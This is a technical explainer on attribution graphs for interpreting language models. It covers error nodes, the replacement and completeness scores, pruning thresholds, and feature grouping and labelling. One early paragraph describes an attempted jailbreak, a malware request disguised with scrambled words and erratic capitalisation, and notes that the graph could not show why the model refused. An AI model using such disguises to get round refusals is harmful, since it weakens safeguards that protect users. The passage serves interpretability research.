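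A reader tracing a graph backwards will naturally follow the labelled nodes and can easily overlook the error nodes. Suppose that Gemma writes "Texas" into the residual stream at layer 10 and the transcoder fails to capture it. A later "say Austin" feature then receives part of its input from the error node at layer 10 and part directly from a "Dallas" feature. A reader who follows only the features will find a path from Dallas to Austin with no Texas in it, and may conclude that the model has memorised the pair. This mistake is plausible because real graphs do contain such shortcuts. Lindsey and colleagues found direct paths from Dallas to Austin in Gemma's graph alongside the path through Texas. To tell a genuine shortcut from a gap in the graph, the reader has to check how much of the "say Austin" feature's input comes from error nodes.

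The worst published case is a graph that Ameisen and colleagues made for an attempted jailbreak, a request for malware disguised with scrambled words and erratic capital letters. The model refused. The graph had refusal-related features at the end of the prompt, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from. The model may have decoded the scrambled words and detected a harmful request, or it may have reacted to the strange formatting. The graph is compatible with both explanations, which have different consequences for safety.

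Ameisen and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the prompt was unlike typical text and the transcoder was likely to predict the model's activity poorly on it. So graphs are likely to be worst on unusual inputs, and jailbreaks are often unusual by design.

### What the missing activity might be

Transcoders make errors partly because they have too few features. Ameisen and colleagues think even their dictionaries of 30 million features are too small to cover every concept the model might know about. They call the unobserved part of the model's mechanisms "dark matter". If the dictionaries are too small, rare concepts should be more likely than common ones to end up in error nodes.

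More detailed evidence comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which resemble transcoders but reconstruct the activations they take as input. Marks and colleagues built circuits out of SAE features and error nodes. The circuits largely stopped working when they removed the residual stream error nodes, but removing the error nodes for MLP and attention outputs did much less damage.

A later replication on Gemma-2 (2B) investigated why. The model had to choose the right verb form after phrases like "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb must agree with "girls". Replacing the residual-stream errors in the circuit with their average values destroyed performance. Restoring a small group of SAE features in the middle-to-late layers brought it back completely, even with the errors still averaged. So the errors seem to have mattered mainly because those features depended on them. The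 most influential error node, at layer 17, had a strong edge to a "plural subject" feature at layer 18, and the importance of the errors dropped sharply after that.

A possible explanation is that the model builds up some concepts over several layers, and that an SAE trained on a single layer has no feature for the unfinished version. The error at layer 17 would then contain a partly formed "plural subject". The researchers did not complete the analysis they had planned to test this hypothesis. They also considered whether errors contain logical combinations of simpler features, such as "plural and subject". They tested this by training simple classifiers on the error vectors, but the results were inconclusive.

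These findings apply only partly to the public tools. The most damaging errors were in the residual stream, which carries everything the model has computed so far, whereas circuit-tracer's error nodes cover only MLP outputs. But if the hypothesis also holds for transcoders, a feature that gets most of its input from an error node one or two layers below may be the first labelled appearance of a concept the model had already started to form. This problem might be smaller for CLTs, since their features can contribute to several layers.

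### From edge weights to influence

An error node may affect the output through features as well as directly, so the size of its edge to the output isn't a good measure of its importance. The tools therefore add up its effect over all paths. They first take the absolute values of the weights on the edges into each node and divide each by their total, so that each node's inputs add up to 1. For example, a feature with inputs of 4, −1 and 5 gets shares of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. These shares form a matrix $A$, in which $A_{ts}$ is the share of target $t$'s input that comes from source $s$.

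The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The matrix $A^2$ contains the total strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, since

$$(A^2)_{ts} = \sum_{u} A_{tu}\,A_{us},$$

and $A^3$ does the same for three-step paths. Adding the paths of every length gives

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

Edges only run forwards, so no path is longer than the number of nodes and the sum comes to an end. There is also a shortcut for computing it. If $S = I + B$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, then $S - AS = I$, because every term except the first cancels. Therefore $S = (I-A)^{-1}$ and

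$$B = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

A node's influence is its entry in the row of $B$ that belongs to the output. If the graph has several outputs, the tools average their rows, weighted by the probability of each output. (Anyone who reimplements this should be careful with the pseudocode that Ameisen and colleagues published. Taken literally, it multiplies $B$ by the output weights on the wrong side, which would give every node an influence of zero.)

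Influence measured this way has no sign. An error node with a large negative effect on "Austin" can have as much influence as one with an equally large positive effect. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), however, defines influence as a signed contribution and takes absolute values only when ranking features.

### The two scores on a small graph

Take a graph with one token T, two features F1 and F2, three error nodes R1, R2 and R3, and one output. After normalization, the edges are as follows:

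- F1 receives 0.8 from T and 0.2 from R1.
- F2 receives 0.5 from F1 and 0.5 from R2.
- The output receives 0.3 from F1, 0.6 from F2 and 0.1 from R3.

F1 affects the output directly and also through F2, so both routes count towards its influence. T and R1 can only act through F1.

| Node | Calculation | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|
| F2 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.60 |
| T | 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.48 |
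| R1 | 0.6 × 0.2 | 0.12 |
| R2 | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.30 |
| R3 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Every path begins at a token or an error node, so the influences of T, R1, R2 and R3 add up to 1. The replacement score $R$ is the tokens' share of this total:

$$R = \frac{0.48}{0.48 + 0.12 + 0.30 + 0.10} = 0.48$$

So 48% of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt, and the other 52% starts at error nodes.

The completeness score $C$ asks how much of each node's immediate input comes from tokens or features, and averages the answers, giving more weight to nodes with more influence. The shares are 0.9 for the output, 0.8 for F1 and 0.5 for F2. The output has a weight of 1 and each feature has a weight of 0.6:

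$$C = \frac{1 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.6 + 0.6} = \frac{1.68}{2.2} \approx 0.76$$

The scores differ because only the replacement score compounds errors along a path. F2 receives half of its input from F1, and the completeness score counts that half as explained. The replacement score also includes the error in F1's own input, which is a fifth of that input, so only 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of F2's input traces back to the token. Ameisen and colleagues describe completeness as giving more "partial credit".

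The exact relationship is simple. In the formula for $C$, the numerator falls short of the denominator by the total influence that enters through error edges, which is $1 - R$. The denominator is the average number of edges on a path from a token or error node to the output, weighted by the strength of the path. Calling this average length $L$,

$$C = 1 - \frac{1-R}{L}.$$

In the small graph, $L$ is 2.2, and 1 − 0.52/2.2 is again 0.76. Completeness therefore measures the average loss per step, while the replacement score measures the loss over the full path back to the prompt.

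The definition of completeness doesn't make clear which nodes to average over. Tokens and error nodes have no inputs, so none of their input comes from errors, and a program that averages over every node could count them as fully explained. The small graph would then score 2.68/3.2, or 0.84, and the error nodes would help to raise a score that is supposed to penalise them. Published definitions don't rule this out. *Cross-Layer TopK* averages over "each node", and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* refers to the incoming edges of "all nodes". Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer computes influence in graph.py, and running the small graph through it would show which nodes it counts. A score of 0.76 means that it counts only nodes with inputs, and 0.84 means that it counts all of them. The replacement score doesn't have this problem, so it is safer to compare across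 programs.

### Similar completeness, different replacement

The difference between the scores can be large. Ameisen and colleagues made two graphs for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which their 18-layer model completes with "telephone". One used a CLT and the other used PLTs, with 10 million features each. The last column is calculated with the formula above.

| Transcoders | Completeness score | Replacement score | Implied average path length |
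|---|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.0 |
| PLTs | 0.78 | 0.37 | 2.9 |

The PLT graph explains less of the answer than the other graph, even though their completeness scores are similar. At each step, the two graphs lose similar shares of influence to error nodes, 20% and 22%. But the PLT graph has longer paths, so errors have more opportunities to enter, and almost two-thirds of the influence on "telephone" starts at error nodes.

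(These figures also suggest that Anthropic averages completeness only over nodes with inputs. Otherwise the CLT graph's implied path length would be about 1, which would leave almost no room for features between the prompt and the output. But circuit-tracer is a separate program and may do it differently.)

Path lengths that Ameisen and colleagues measured on another prompt are consistent with this. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the PLT graph. The PLT graph contained a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. If each of seven steps loses 10% to errors, only 48% of the influence at the end traces back to the start, even though every node on the path is 90% explained. The transcoder for one layer may also lack a Copenhagen feature, in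 which case the reader can't trace the path any further.

The CLT graph's higher replacement score makes it better for tracing an answer back to the prompt, but it is not evidence that the original model takes the same shorter route. Part of the CLT graph's advantage comes from having fewer steps, and the original model may take some of the steps that are missing.

The number of active features also affects the scores. *Cross-Layer TopK* compares four transcoder designs on the same 100 prompts. Its own design, which sets one limit on active features across all layers, beat ordinary per-layer TopK by 0.04 on replacement but only 0.008 on completeness. Both designs had 360 active features per token. A JumpReLU design came second on replacement despite having the worst reconstruction error of the four. The paper attributes this to the JumpReLU design's 452 active features per token, which gave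 influence more paths through features. Replacement scores are therefore most informative for comparing transcoders with similar numbers of active features.

A score also depends on which graph it describes. The figures for the "telephone" prompt count only the errors as unexplained, but after pruning, the removed nodes count as errors too. Neuronpedia uses the same two names for the scores of the subgraph that a user builds from pinned nodes. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, these versions count only influence that comes from or flows through the grouped features. If a user of the small graph pinned F1 but not F2, only the direct route from T through F1 would count, and the replacement score would fall from 0.48 to 0.24 even though the transcoders had not changed.

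### High scores without a good explanation

A perfect replacement score is easy to get. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski report a score of 1.0 for graphs built from all of a model's MLP neurons. Such a graph has no errors because nothing has to be reconstructed, but it has far too many nodes to read. The score measures how much of the influence passes through the chosen units, whether or not a person can understand them, so it is useful only alongside the number of nodes and some evidence that their labels are right.

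Taking absolute values can also make bad transcoders look better than they are. Suppose the MLP's true output is 10 in the direction that some target reads. If the features supply 7, the error is 3 and the features get 70% of the credit. If they supply 20, the error is −10 and they still get 67%, although the error is more than three times as large. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero instead, which in the second case would give the features 100% of the credit.

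A high score also doesn't rule out a difference in mechanism. A graph made entirely of features like the layer-5 one described earlier, which skips a step without any reconstruction error, would score 1.0 on both measures.

A graph can have a good overall score even when its errors are concentrated in the path a claim depends on. The small graph has a completeness score of 0.76, but half of F2's input comes from the error node R2, which accounts for 30% of all the influence on the output. Anyone claiming that T activates F1, F1 activates F2 and F2 produces the output should check the inputs of each node in that chain and report that half of F2's input is unexplained.

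## Choosing a pruning threshold and knowing what it removes

Readers can check a node's inputs only if the graph still shows them, and the tools hide most of a graph before displaying it. Even for a short prompt, the full graph can have millions of edges. Pruning removes the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output, and the user chooses how much influence to keep. Depending on that choice, pruning may remove an error node like R2, which supplies half of F2's input in the small graph above.

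### How pruning works

The algorithm, which Ameisen and colleagues designed, prunes the nodes first and then the edges. It sorts the nodes by their influence on the output, largest first, and computes a running total as a share of the whole:

$$c_k = \frac{I_1 + I_2 + \cdots + I_k}{I_1 + I_2 + \cdots + I_n}$$

Here $I_k$ is the influence of the $k$-th node on the list and $n$ is the number of nodes. The algorithm keeps nodes from the top of the list until the running total reaches the node threshold and discards the rest, so a higher threshold removes fewer nodes.

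To prune the edges, the algorithm recalculates influence using only the remaining nodes. Each edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ gets the score $A_{ts} I_t$, which is the share of the target's input that the edge supplies, multiplied by the target's influence. (An output node has no influence on itself, so the algorithm uses its probability instead.) The algorithm then sorts the edges by score and cuts the list at the edge threshold.

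Ameisen and colleagues set the thresholds to about 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges. They call this choice "arbitrary" and say they picked the values by hand to keep the important paths while making graphs small enough to read. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses the same values, which are also the documented defaults for the command-line version of circuit-tracer, a library by Hanna and colleagues. The example code in the library's paper sets the edge threshold to 0.95, so copying it produces a sparser graph than the command-line defaults do.

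Pruning with Anthropic's defaults typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so users have good reason to prune harder.

Small changes to the thresholds have large effects. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned graphs of short factual prompts at three pairs of settings. The edge counts below are calculated from the paper's figures for how many edges appeared under all three pairs, two, or only one.

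| Node threshold | Edge threshold | Edges left (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 625 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 6,800 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 25,000 |

The loosest pair keeps about 40 times as many edges as the strictest. (The paper credits the first 625 edges with 78% of the total influence and the next 6,200 with 45%, so the two percentages must use different totals.)

### Which error nodes survive

The small graph from the previous section shows what this can do to error nodes. Its nodes rank as follows:

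| Node | Influence | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| F2 | 0.60 | 27.3% |
| F1 | 0.60 | 54.5% |
| T | 0.48 | 76.4% |
| R2 | 0.30 | 90.0% |
| R1 | 0.12 | 95.5% |
| R3 | 0.10 | 100% |

Ameisen and colleagues' pseudocode keeps a node only if its running total is no higher than the threshold. At 0.8, it keeps F2, F1 and T and removes all three error nodes. The pruned graph has a chain from T through F1 and F2 to the output, and a direct edge from F1 to the output. It does not show that 52% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes.

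The public tools seem to use a different rule. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, circuit-tracer's documentation and Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* describe keeping the most influential nodes until their combined influence reaches the threshold. T brings the total only to 76.4%, so this rule also keeps R2, and the reader can see that half of F2's input is unexplained. At a threshold of 0.75, even this rule removes R2. In a real graph, the two rules differ by only one node among hundreds, so the difference rarely matters.

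Both results rest on the assumption that error nodes can be pruned like any other node. The pseudocode doesn't exempt them, but it must be incomplete, because taken literally it would also delete the output node. A working program has to exempt output nodes and may exempt other types. Users can check whether error nodes are exempt by reading the pruning code in circuit-tracer's graph.py or by pruning a graph at a very strict setting such as 0.1. If all 286 error nodes of an 11-token Gemma-2 (2B) prompt remain, the program exempts them.

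If it doesn't, the completeness score of the full graph shows whether pruning could remove every error node. The influences of all the nodes add up to the average path length $L$, because each path adds its strength to every node on it except the output. The error nodes contribute $1-R$ to this sum, where $R$ is the replacement score. Their share of the sum is therefore $1-C$ by the earlier formula, where $C$ is the completeness score averaged over nodes with inputs. If $C$ is at least as high as the node threshold, the other nodes can reach the threshold without the error nodes, so pruning can remove them all. The small graph has a completeness score of 0.76, so at a threshold of 0.8 the tools' rule had to keep at least one error node. The CLT graph for "telephone" had a score of 0.80, right at the default threshold.

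Pruning probably won't remove every error node from a real graph, because the largest ones have more influence than many features. In Anthropic's jailbreak graph, almost all the nodes left on the disguised words were error nodes. The greater risk is that pruning removes many small error nodes. Suppose 50 error nodes each have 0.4% of the total influence and every other node has more. A threshold of 0.8 removes all 50. Together they have 20% of the total, but that total counts each path once for every node on it. With an average path length of 2.9, as in the PLT graph for "telephone", 58% of the influence on the output would start at those 50 nodes.

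A threshold of 0.8 doesn't mean that the graph explains 80% of the answer. Ameisen and colleagues do write that their default settings reduce the behaviour explained by only 20%, but they call this reading of the thresholds very rough.

### Losing a shortcut

Pruning edges can also change the story a graph tells. After the first step has removed the error nodes from the small graph, the algorithm rescales the inputs that remain so that they add up to 1 again. F1 now appears to supply all of F2's input instead of half. Four edges are left, with these shares of the total edge score:

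- T to F1: 37.5%
- F1 to F2: 25%
- F2 to the output: 25%
- F1 to the output: 12.5%

At the default edge threshold of 0.98, all four edges stay. At 0.85, the first three are enough to meet the threshold, so pruning removes the direct edge from F1 to the output and leaves a single chain. The removed edge supplied 30% of the output's input in the full graph. If F1 stood for "Dallas", F2 for "Texas" and the output for "Austin", the reader would conclude that the model reached Austin only through Texas, when part of the answer came from a direct association.

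The same thing could happen with Gemma's Dallas graph, which contains both kinds of path. Before claiming that a model took an intermediate step *instead of* a shortcut, readers should check the unpruned graph for the shortcut.

### Recalculating the scores

To count removed nodes as errors, Lindsey and colleagues add the output of each removed feature or token to the error node at the same layer and position. They then calculate the replacement score as usual.

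In the small graph, hiding the three error nodes leaves the replacement score at 0.48 and the completeness score at 0.76, because this method still counts the errors. If stricter pruning also removes F1, its contributions to F2 and to the output become errors, so F2 has no explained input left and T has no route to the output. The replacement score falls to 0 and the completeness score to 0.38. F2 still has a visible edge to the output, but the graph no longer shows where F2's activity came from.

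If a program ignored the missing nodes and rescaled the rest, all of the influence would appear to start at T, because the error nodes would be gone. Both scores would then be 1, and a poor explanation would look perfect after pruning.

Lindsey and colleagues' method also has a small weakness. It combines the removed features' outputs with the errors before taking absolute values, so the two can cancel. If a removed feature contributed 3 to a target and the error at the same place contributed −3, the combined error contributes nothing to it. Pruning could then raise the score slightly even though the graph has lost a feature.

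A score quoted with a graph could describe the full graph or the pruned one. The file that circuit-tracer writes for the browser contains only the nodes and edges left after pruning, and Neuronpedia's published format for these files has no field for either score. It is safest to save the full graph first, using the library's option to write it to a separate file, and calculate the scores from that. Scores for the pruned graph are also useful if they count the removed nodes as errors, because they then show how much the displayed part explains.

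### Cuts made before pruning

The full graph isn't complete either. The library limits which outputs it traces and how many features it traces back from.

On a prompt with many plausible continuations, the ten outputs that the tool traces by default might cover only 60% of the probability, leaving the other 40% unexplained. A low-probability token won't be in the graph unless the user asks for it. This matters to anyone who wants to know why a model did *not* give a certain answer.

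The documented default limit is 7,500 features per graph. The number of active features grows in proportion to prompt length, so whether a graph reaches the limit depends on both the prompt and the transcoders. The Gemma-2 (2B) CLT had 9 active features per token at the layer that Shabalin and Piotrowski measured. If the other 25 layers are similar, a prompt reaches the limit at about 32 tokens. The small Gemma-3 (4B) set has around 1,600 active features per token across all layers, so a prompt reaches the limit at five tokens.

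The program chooses which features to trace by their influence, which it can't calculate exactly until it has traced them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore work backwards from the output. They trace the nodes that feed it, estimate which unexplored nodes have the most influence, trace those next, and repeat until they reach the limit. Until then, they count unexplored nodes as errors. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes a similar procedure in circuit-tracer, which updates its estimates from time to time.

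The features left out are unlikely to matter much individually. But the estimates favour features close to the output, because a feature that acts only through unexplored features has no measured influence yet. If a long prompt's graph seems to show little activity in the early layers, it's worth raising the limit before drawing conclusions.

### What the ranking can get wrong

Some evidence supports using influence as a basis for pruning. Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much the output distribution changed. Influence predicted the size of the change best, followed by the strength of the feature's direct edge to the output, and then the feature's activation. This supports ranking nodes by influence on average, but the ranking can still be wrong for particular nodes.

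One reason is that the ranking ignores sign. Suppose a feature adds 3 to the score for "Austin" directly and subtracts 3 from it through another feature. The two effects cancel, but the ranking counts both in full, so pruning will probably keep the first feature.

Features that matter can also rank too low. Suppose a target feature receives inputs of 50, −49 and 2, and activates only when its total input is above 2. The total is 3, so the feature is active, but without the input of 2 the total would be 1 and the feature would be inactive. The absolute values of the inputs sum to 101, so the source of that input gets only 2% of the credit and is an obvious candidate for removal.

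The edges that remain after pruning keep their signs. In Anthropic's graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for example, the basketball features have positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football". Readers should check the sign of each edge in a path before describing one node as promoting another.

The ranking can also undervalue features that help determine which of several likely outputs the model produces. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* studied how Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an" before a word they have yet to write, such as "accountant". Features for the planned word mediated only a small part of the influence in the graph. The paper suggests that much of the rest went through nodes that detect the need for an article and make both "a" and "an" more likely. But in examples that called for "an", switching off the features for the planned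 word made the correct article less likely, so they were partly responsible for the choice despite their small influence in the graph.

Strict pruning could remove such features and leave only the nodes that explain why an article comes next. Circuit-tracer can also trace back from the difference between two output scores. A node that raises "a" and "an" by the same amount then has no direct effect on the target, and nodes that favour one over the other rank higher. For the Dallas prompt, tracing the difference between "Austin" and another Texan city would better show why the model outputs "Austin" than tracing "Austin" alone.

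### Sparser transcoders or more pruning

A user who wants a smaller graph can choose transcoders with fewer active features instead of pruning harder. Lindsey and colleagues tested both options on GPT-2, using CLTs with the same design but different numbers of active features. They pruned the CLTs' graphs at various thresholds and compared the replacement scores of graphs that ended up equally sparse.

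Graphs scored best when they combined denser transcoders with some pruning. Graphs of the same size from very sparse transcoders with no pruning scored worse, and too much pruning also lowered the score. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that transcoders should have about 5 to 10 times as many active features as the user wants to see in the pruned graph, so a graph with 20 features per token would need 100 to 200 active features. Anthropic's default thresholds remove about nine nodes in ten, a roughly tenfold reduction at the upper end of the estimated range.

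This makes sense, because training has to limit the number of features before anyone has chosen an output to explain, whereas pruning can keep the features that matter for that output. It also means a set with few active features isn't automatically the better choice for readable graphs.

Most users can't train their own transcoders, but some can choose between public sets, such as the small and big ones for Gemma-3 (4B). Even the small set has about 1,600 active features per token. By this rule, that would be dense enough for graphs with 160 to 320 features per token, far more than anyone could read. The big set probably reconstructs the MLP outputs better, but its graphs would need much heavier pruning. However, the estimate is for CLTs on a small model, and both Gemma sets are PLTs.

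### Thresholds in shared graphs

Two people who open a graph of the same prompt may see different nodes. Users can change the generation and pruning settings when they make a graph on Neuronpedia, according to the site's *The Residual Stream*. Readers can then filter the display further, so the graph creator's settings affect what they see first.

A graph file can record the node threshold the author used for pruning, along with a second threshold that the interface applies to each node's stored influence value when it first displays the graph. A reader can change this display threshold but can't bring back nodes the author pruned before saving the file. If an author prunes at 0.8 and sets the display to 0.6, a reader can recover the nodes between 0.6 and 0.8 but would need to generate a new graph to see any beyond 0.8. Edges have no corresponding display threshold.

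In the small graph, a display threshold of 0.6 leaves only F2, F1 and T visible. R2 is still in the file, but a reader who doesn't change the setting sees no error nodes.

Hanna and colleagues explain that the web address of a circuit-tracer graph also stores the nodes its author pinned, along with their labels and groups. This makes a finished interpretation easy to share, but new readers start with the author's selection. In Neuronpedia's graph files, both thresholds are optional, as are the limits on outputs and features. The metadata needs only a name, a model, a prompt and the prompt's tokens, so a valid upload may contain no record of how its author pruned the graph.

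### Finding out which conclusions survive

Because the thresholds are arbitrary, a reader should try several and see whether the conclusion changes. This adds little running time, since pruning is fast and the attribution has to run only once. Parekh pruned graphs at nine pairs of settings and combined the results in 0.19 seconds, which added 5.5% to the running time.

If someone tries node thresholds of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 and loosens the edge threshold at the same time, each graph will normally contain the previous one. The edges that appear in all three are then just the edges of the strictest graph, so the other two graphs don't narrow the set. This happened on all 70 prompts that Parekh tested, 50 with Gemma-2 (2B) and 20 with Llama-3.2 (1B).

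Parekh tightens one threshold while loosening the other. A node threshold of 0.6 with an edge threshold of 0.99 keeps few nodes but most of the edges between them, while 0.9 with 0.95 keeps more nodes but fewer of the edges between them. Across nine such threshold pairs, two graphs of the same prompt shared on average about a third of the edges that appeared in either. The edges common to all nine graphs matched the result of a single pair on only 8 of the Gemma prompts and none of the Llama prompts.

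The edges that survive every setting seem to matter more. On 20 prompts, Parekh copied the activations of the nodes they connect from one prompt into another with a different answer, and measured how far the output moved towards the first prompt's answer. The average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 34.2 for all the nodes that appeared under any setting. Nodes chosen to match the surviving ones in influence produced a shift of only 1.6. Oddly, they did worse than random nodes, and the paper doesn't explain why.

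Varying the thresholds tests only whether a conclusion depends on the pruning, so an edge's survival is still weak evidence about the original model. In a separate test, the correlation between how often an edge survived and the effect of an ablation was only 0.29. All the pruned versions also come from the same full graph, so if the replacement model uses a different mechanism from the original, the wrong edge can survive every setting.

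For a particular claim, the following procedure is usually enough:

1. Save the full graph and calculate its replacement and completeness scores.
2. Write the claim down as a list of nodes and edges, including any edge that it says is absent.
3. Prune the graph at the default thresholds and at several crossed pairs, such as 0.6 with 0.99 and 0.9 with 0.95, and note which of the listed edges survive.
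4. Look up every supposedly absent edge in the full graph, since pruning may have removed it.
5. For each node in the claim, add up the share of its input that comes from error nodes in the full graph, including those that the display hides.

In the small graph, the path from T through F1 and F2 to the output remains at node thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.6, so it doesn't depend on the default threshold. The claim that F2 gets its input only from F1 seems to hold at 0.75 but fails at 0.8, where R2 reappears.

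## Grouping and labelling features

A pruned graph is usually still too large to explain, so people publish a diagram of five to ten labelled boxes. On Neuronpedia, users make this diagram by hand, pinning nodes, sorting them into labelled supernodes and leaving out the rest. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) estimate in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that a full annotation takes one to two hours per graph.

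Each of these steps can introduce its own errors. Even a graph with no error nodes can become a misleading diagram if the user groups or labels features incorrectly.

### Why features need grouping

Transcoders often split what a person would call one concept into many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. In their largest CLT, almost half of the "during" features were active on only one of the twelve prompts. Smaller CLTs split concepts less, but they capture less of the model's computation.

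Splitting can be harmless for a given prompt. When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features are active on the word "Digital", each responding to different capitalisation or contexts. Only the word's initial D matters here, and all three features promote the same later nodes, so it makes sense to put them in one box.

There is no fixed rule for which features to group. Depending on the claim they want to illustrate, Ameisen and colleagues group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar output tokens, or have similar edges. They generally want the features in a supernode to promote each other and to affect later nodes in the same direction. They also tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

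Users who group features can end up assuming the claim that the grouping is supposed to support. For example, to find a word that rhymes with "bent", models seem to use features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", along with dedicated "-ent" rhyme features. Lindsey and colleagues don't know whether the model combines these rough cues or whether the transcoder has split a single rhyme feature. If a user groups them all under the label "rhymes with bent", the reader can't tell that this question is open.

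### How the program draws the arrows

Once the user has chosen the boxes, the program calculates the arrows between them. In Ameisen and colleagues' formula, the edge from a source supernode $s$ to a target supernode $t$ is

$$E_{s\to t} = \frac{\sum_{i \in N_t} f_i \sum_{j \in N_s} A'_{ij}}{\sum_{i \in N_t} f_i}$$

Here $N_s$ and $N_t$ are the features in the source and target supernodes, $A'_{ij}$ is the share of feature $i$'s input that comes from feature $j$, and $f_i$ is the share of feature $i$'s input that comes from outside its own supernode. The program computes how much of each target feature's input comes from the source supernode, then averages over the target supernode, giving less weight to features that get most of their input from their own supernode.

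Suppose a "say Austin" supernode has two features. The first gets 40% of its input from "Texas" features and the rest from other nodes outside its group. The second gets 80% from the first feature, 10% from "Texas" features and 10% from other nodes outside the group. The weights $f_i$ are 1 and 0.2, so the edge from "Texas" is (1 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1)/1.2 = 0.35. A plain average would be 0.25, because it counts both features equally even though the second gets most of its input from the first.

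If the user adds a third feature that promotes "Austin" but gets all its input from nodes outside both groups, the edge falls to 0.42/2.2, or 0.19. The arrow from "Texas" is about half as strong as before, although nothing in the model or the underlying graph has changed. The diagram also doesn't show the sources of the other 60% of the first feature's input unless the user has pinned them too, and some of them may be error nodes.

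### How much a diagram explains

Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure whether their simplified diagrams are sufficient to explain the model's answers. The diagrams often leave out necessary but "boring" parts, such as the features that recognise an addition prompt as a maths problem, and these omissions would lower a sufficiency score. The researchers also left readers to judge whether the groupings make sense.

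That is reasonable for a diagram meant to illustrate one mechanism, but the reader can't tell how much is missing or whether the missing part matters.

Neuronpedia's subgraph scores partly fill this gap because they count every unpinned feature as an error. In the small graph, leaving out F2 lowers the replacement score from 0.48 to 0.24 and the completeness score from 0.76 to 0.42. Comparing the two replacement scores shows that error nodes account for 0.52 of the influence on the output, and the user's decision to leave out F2 accounts for another 0.24.

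Pinning more features is an easy way to raise the scores. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) compared two diagrams of the Dallas prompt, one made by a person and the other by a program.

| Diagram | Pinned features | Supernodes | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made by a person | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Made by a program | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

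The program needed about 22 times as many features to raise the replacement score from 0.30 to 0.53. The person's diagram may well be more useful, since a reader can open and check all 21 features.

The scores also don't depend on the labels or the grouping. If a user swapped the labels "Texas" and "Dallas", or moved half the features into the wrong groups, both scores would stay the same.

### Labels that don't fit

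Ameisen and colleagues say that major sources of error include reconstruction error and the gap between how people interpret features and what the features represent. They could measure this gap best for addition, because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when each feature was active.

Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes when they labelled the same features from text passages. For example, they took one feature to represent any sum that ends in 5, because of the text that followed it in the passages. It actually responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. A true "sum ends in 5" feature would also be active on 7 + 8. In an attribution graph, the wrong label would make an intermediate step look like a result. Few subjects besides arithmetic can be checked so completely, and Ameisen and colleagues expect labels to be worse for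 concepts with many subtle variations, such as refusal.

Some features respond to more than their label suggests, and readers can't tell this from the labelled box alone. The "Michael Jordan" supernode in the basketball graph includes features for other celebrities, and one that is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". Ameisen and colleagues included the "synergy" feature on purpose, because only its response to the name matters for this prompt.

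A feature can also respond to less than its label suggests. A very specific feature can activate in place of a general one on some inputs, so a "US cities" feature might be inactive on New York and Los Angeles. Someone who sees that this feature is missing from a graph about New York could wrongly conclude that the model didn't treat New York as a US city.

Most users start from Neuronpedia's machine-written labels, which appear when they hover over a node. The older labelling method relied mainly on the tokens where a feature is most active, and often missed features that predict the next token. In Lin's example, the old method labelled a feature "citation numbers", even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet writing the label. The token after the most active one was "8" in every passage, and the new method, introduced in June 2025, labelled the feature "say 8".

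The new method also uses the tokens that come after the activating one and the output tokens that the feature promotes, and keeps labels to a few words. Lin acknowledged that it may miss subtle patterns in longer texts but had not yet found a case. When introduced, it covered only layers 16 to 25 of the Gemma-2 (2B) PLTs, so labels in the lower layers, where a model would first recognise "Dallas", presumably still came from the old method.

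Patel and colleagues tested labels made in a similar way. They showed a language model the evidence for one feature and asked it to pick the right description out of ten. It succeeded 80% of the time on ordinary graphs and 73% on arithmetic ones. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time, but a diagram built from 20 features could still easily contain several poor labels. The test also used only passages where the features were strongly active, so it provides little evidence about labels at lower activations.

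In one example from the Dallas prompt, a feature active on "capital" got the label "capital (economics)" because the passages that activate it most strongly are about loans and markets. The feature probably just responds to the word, and the model is presumably not using the financial meaning here.

### Grouping features with probe prompts

Birardi and Paulo group features by how they behave on several related prompts. (Their paper is a revision of *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* from 2025.) A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five probe prompts about them, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The program measures each feature's activity on every probe and applies fixed rules:

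- A feature that peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes gets that word as its name.
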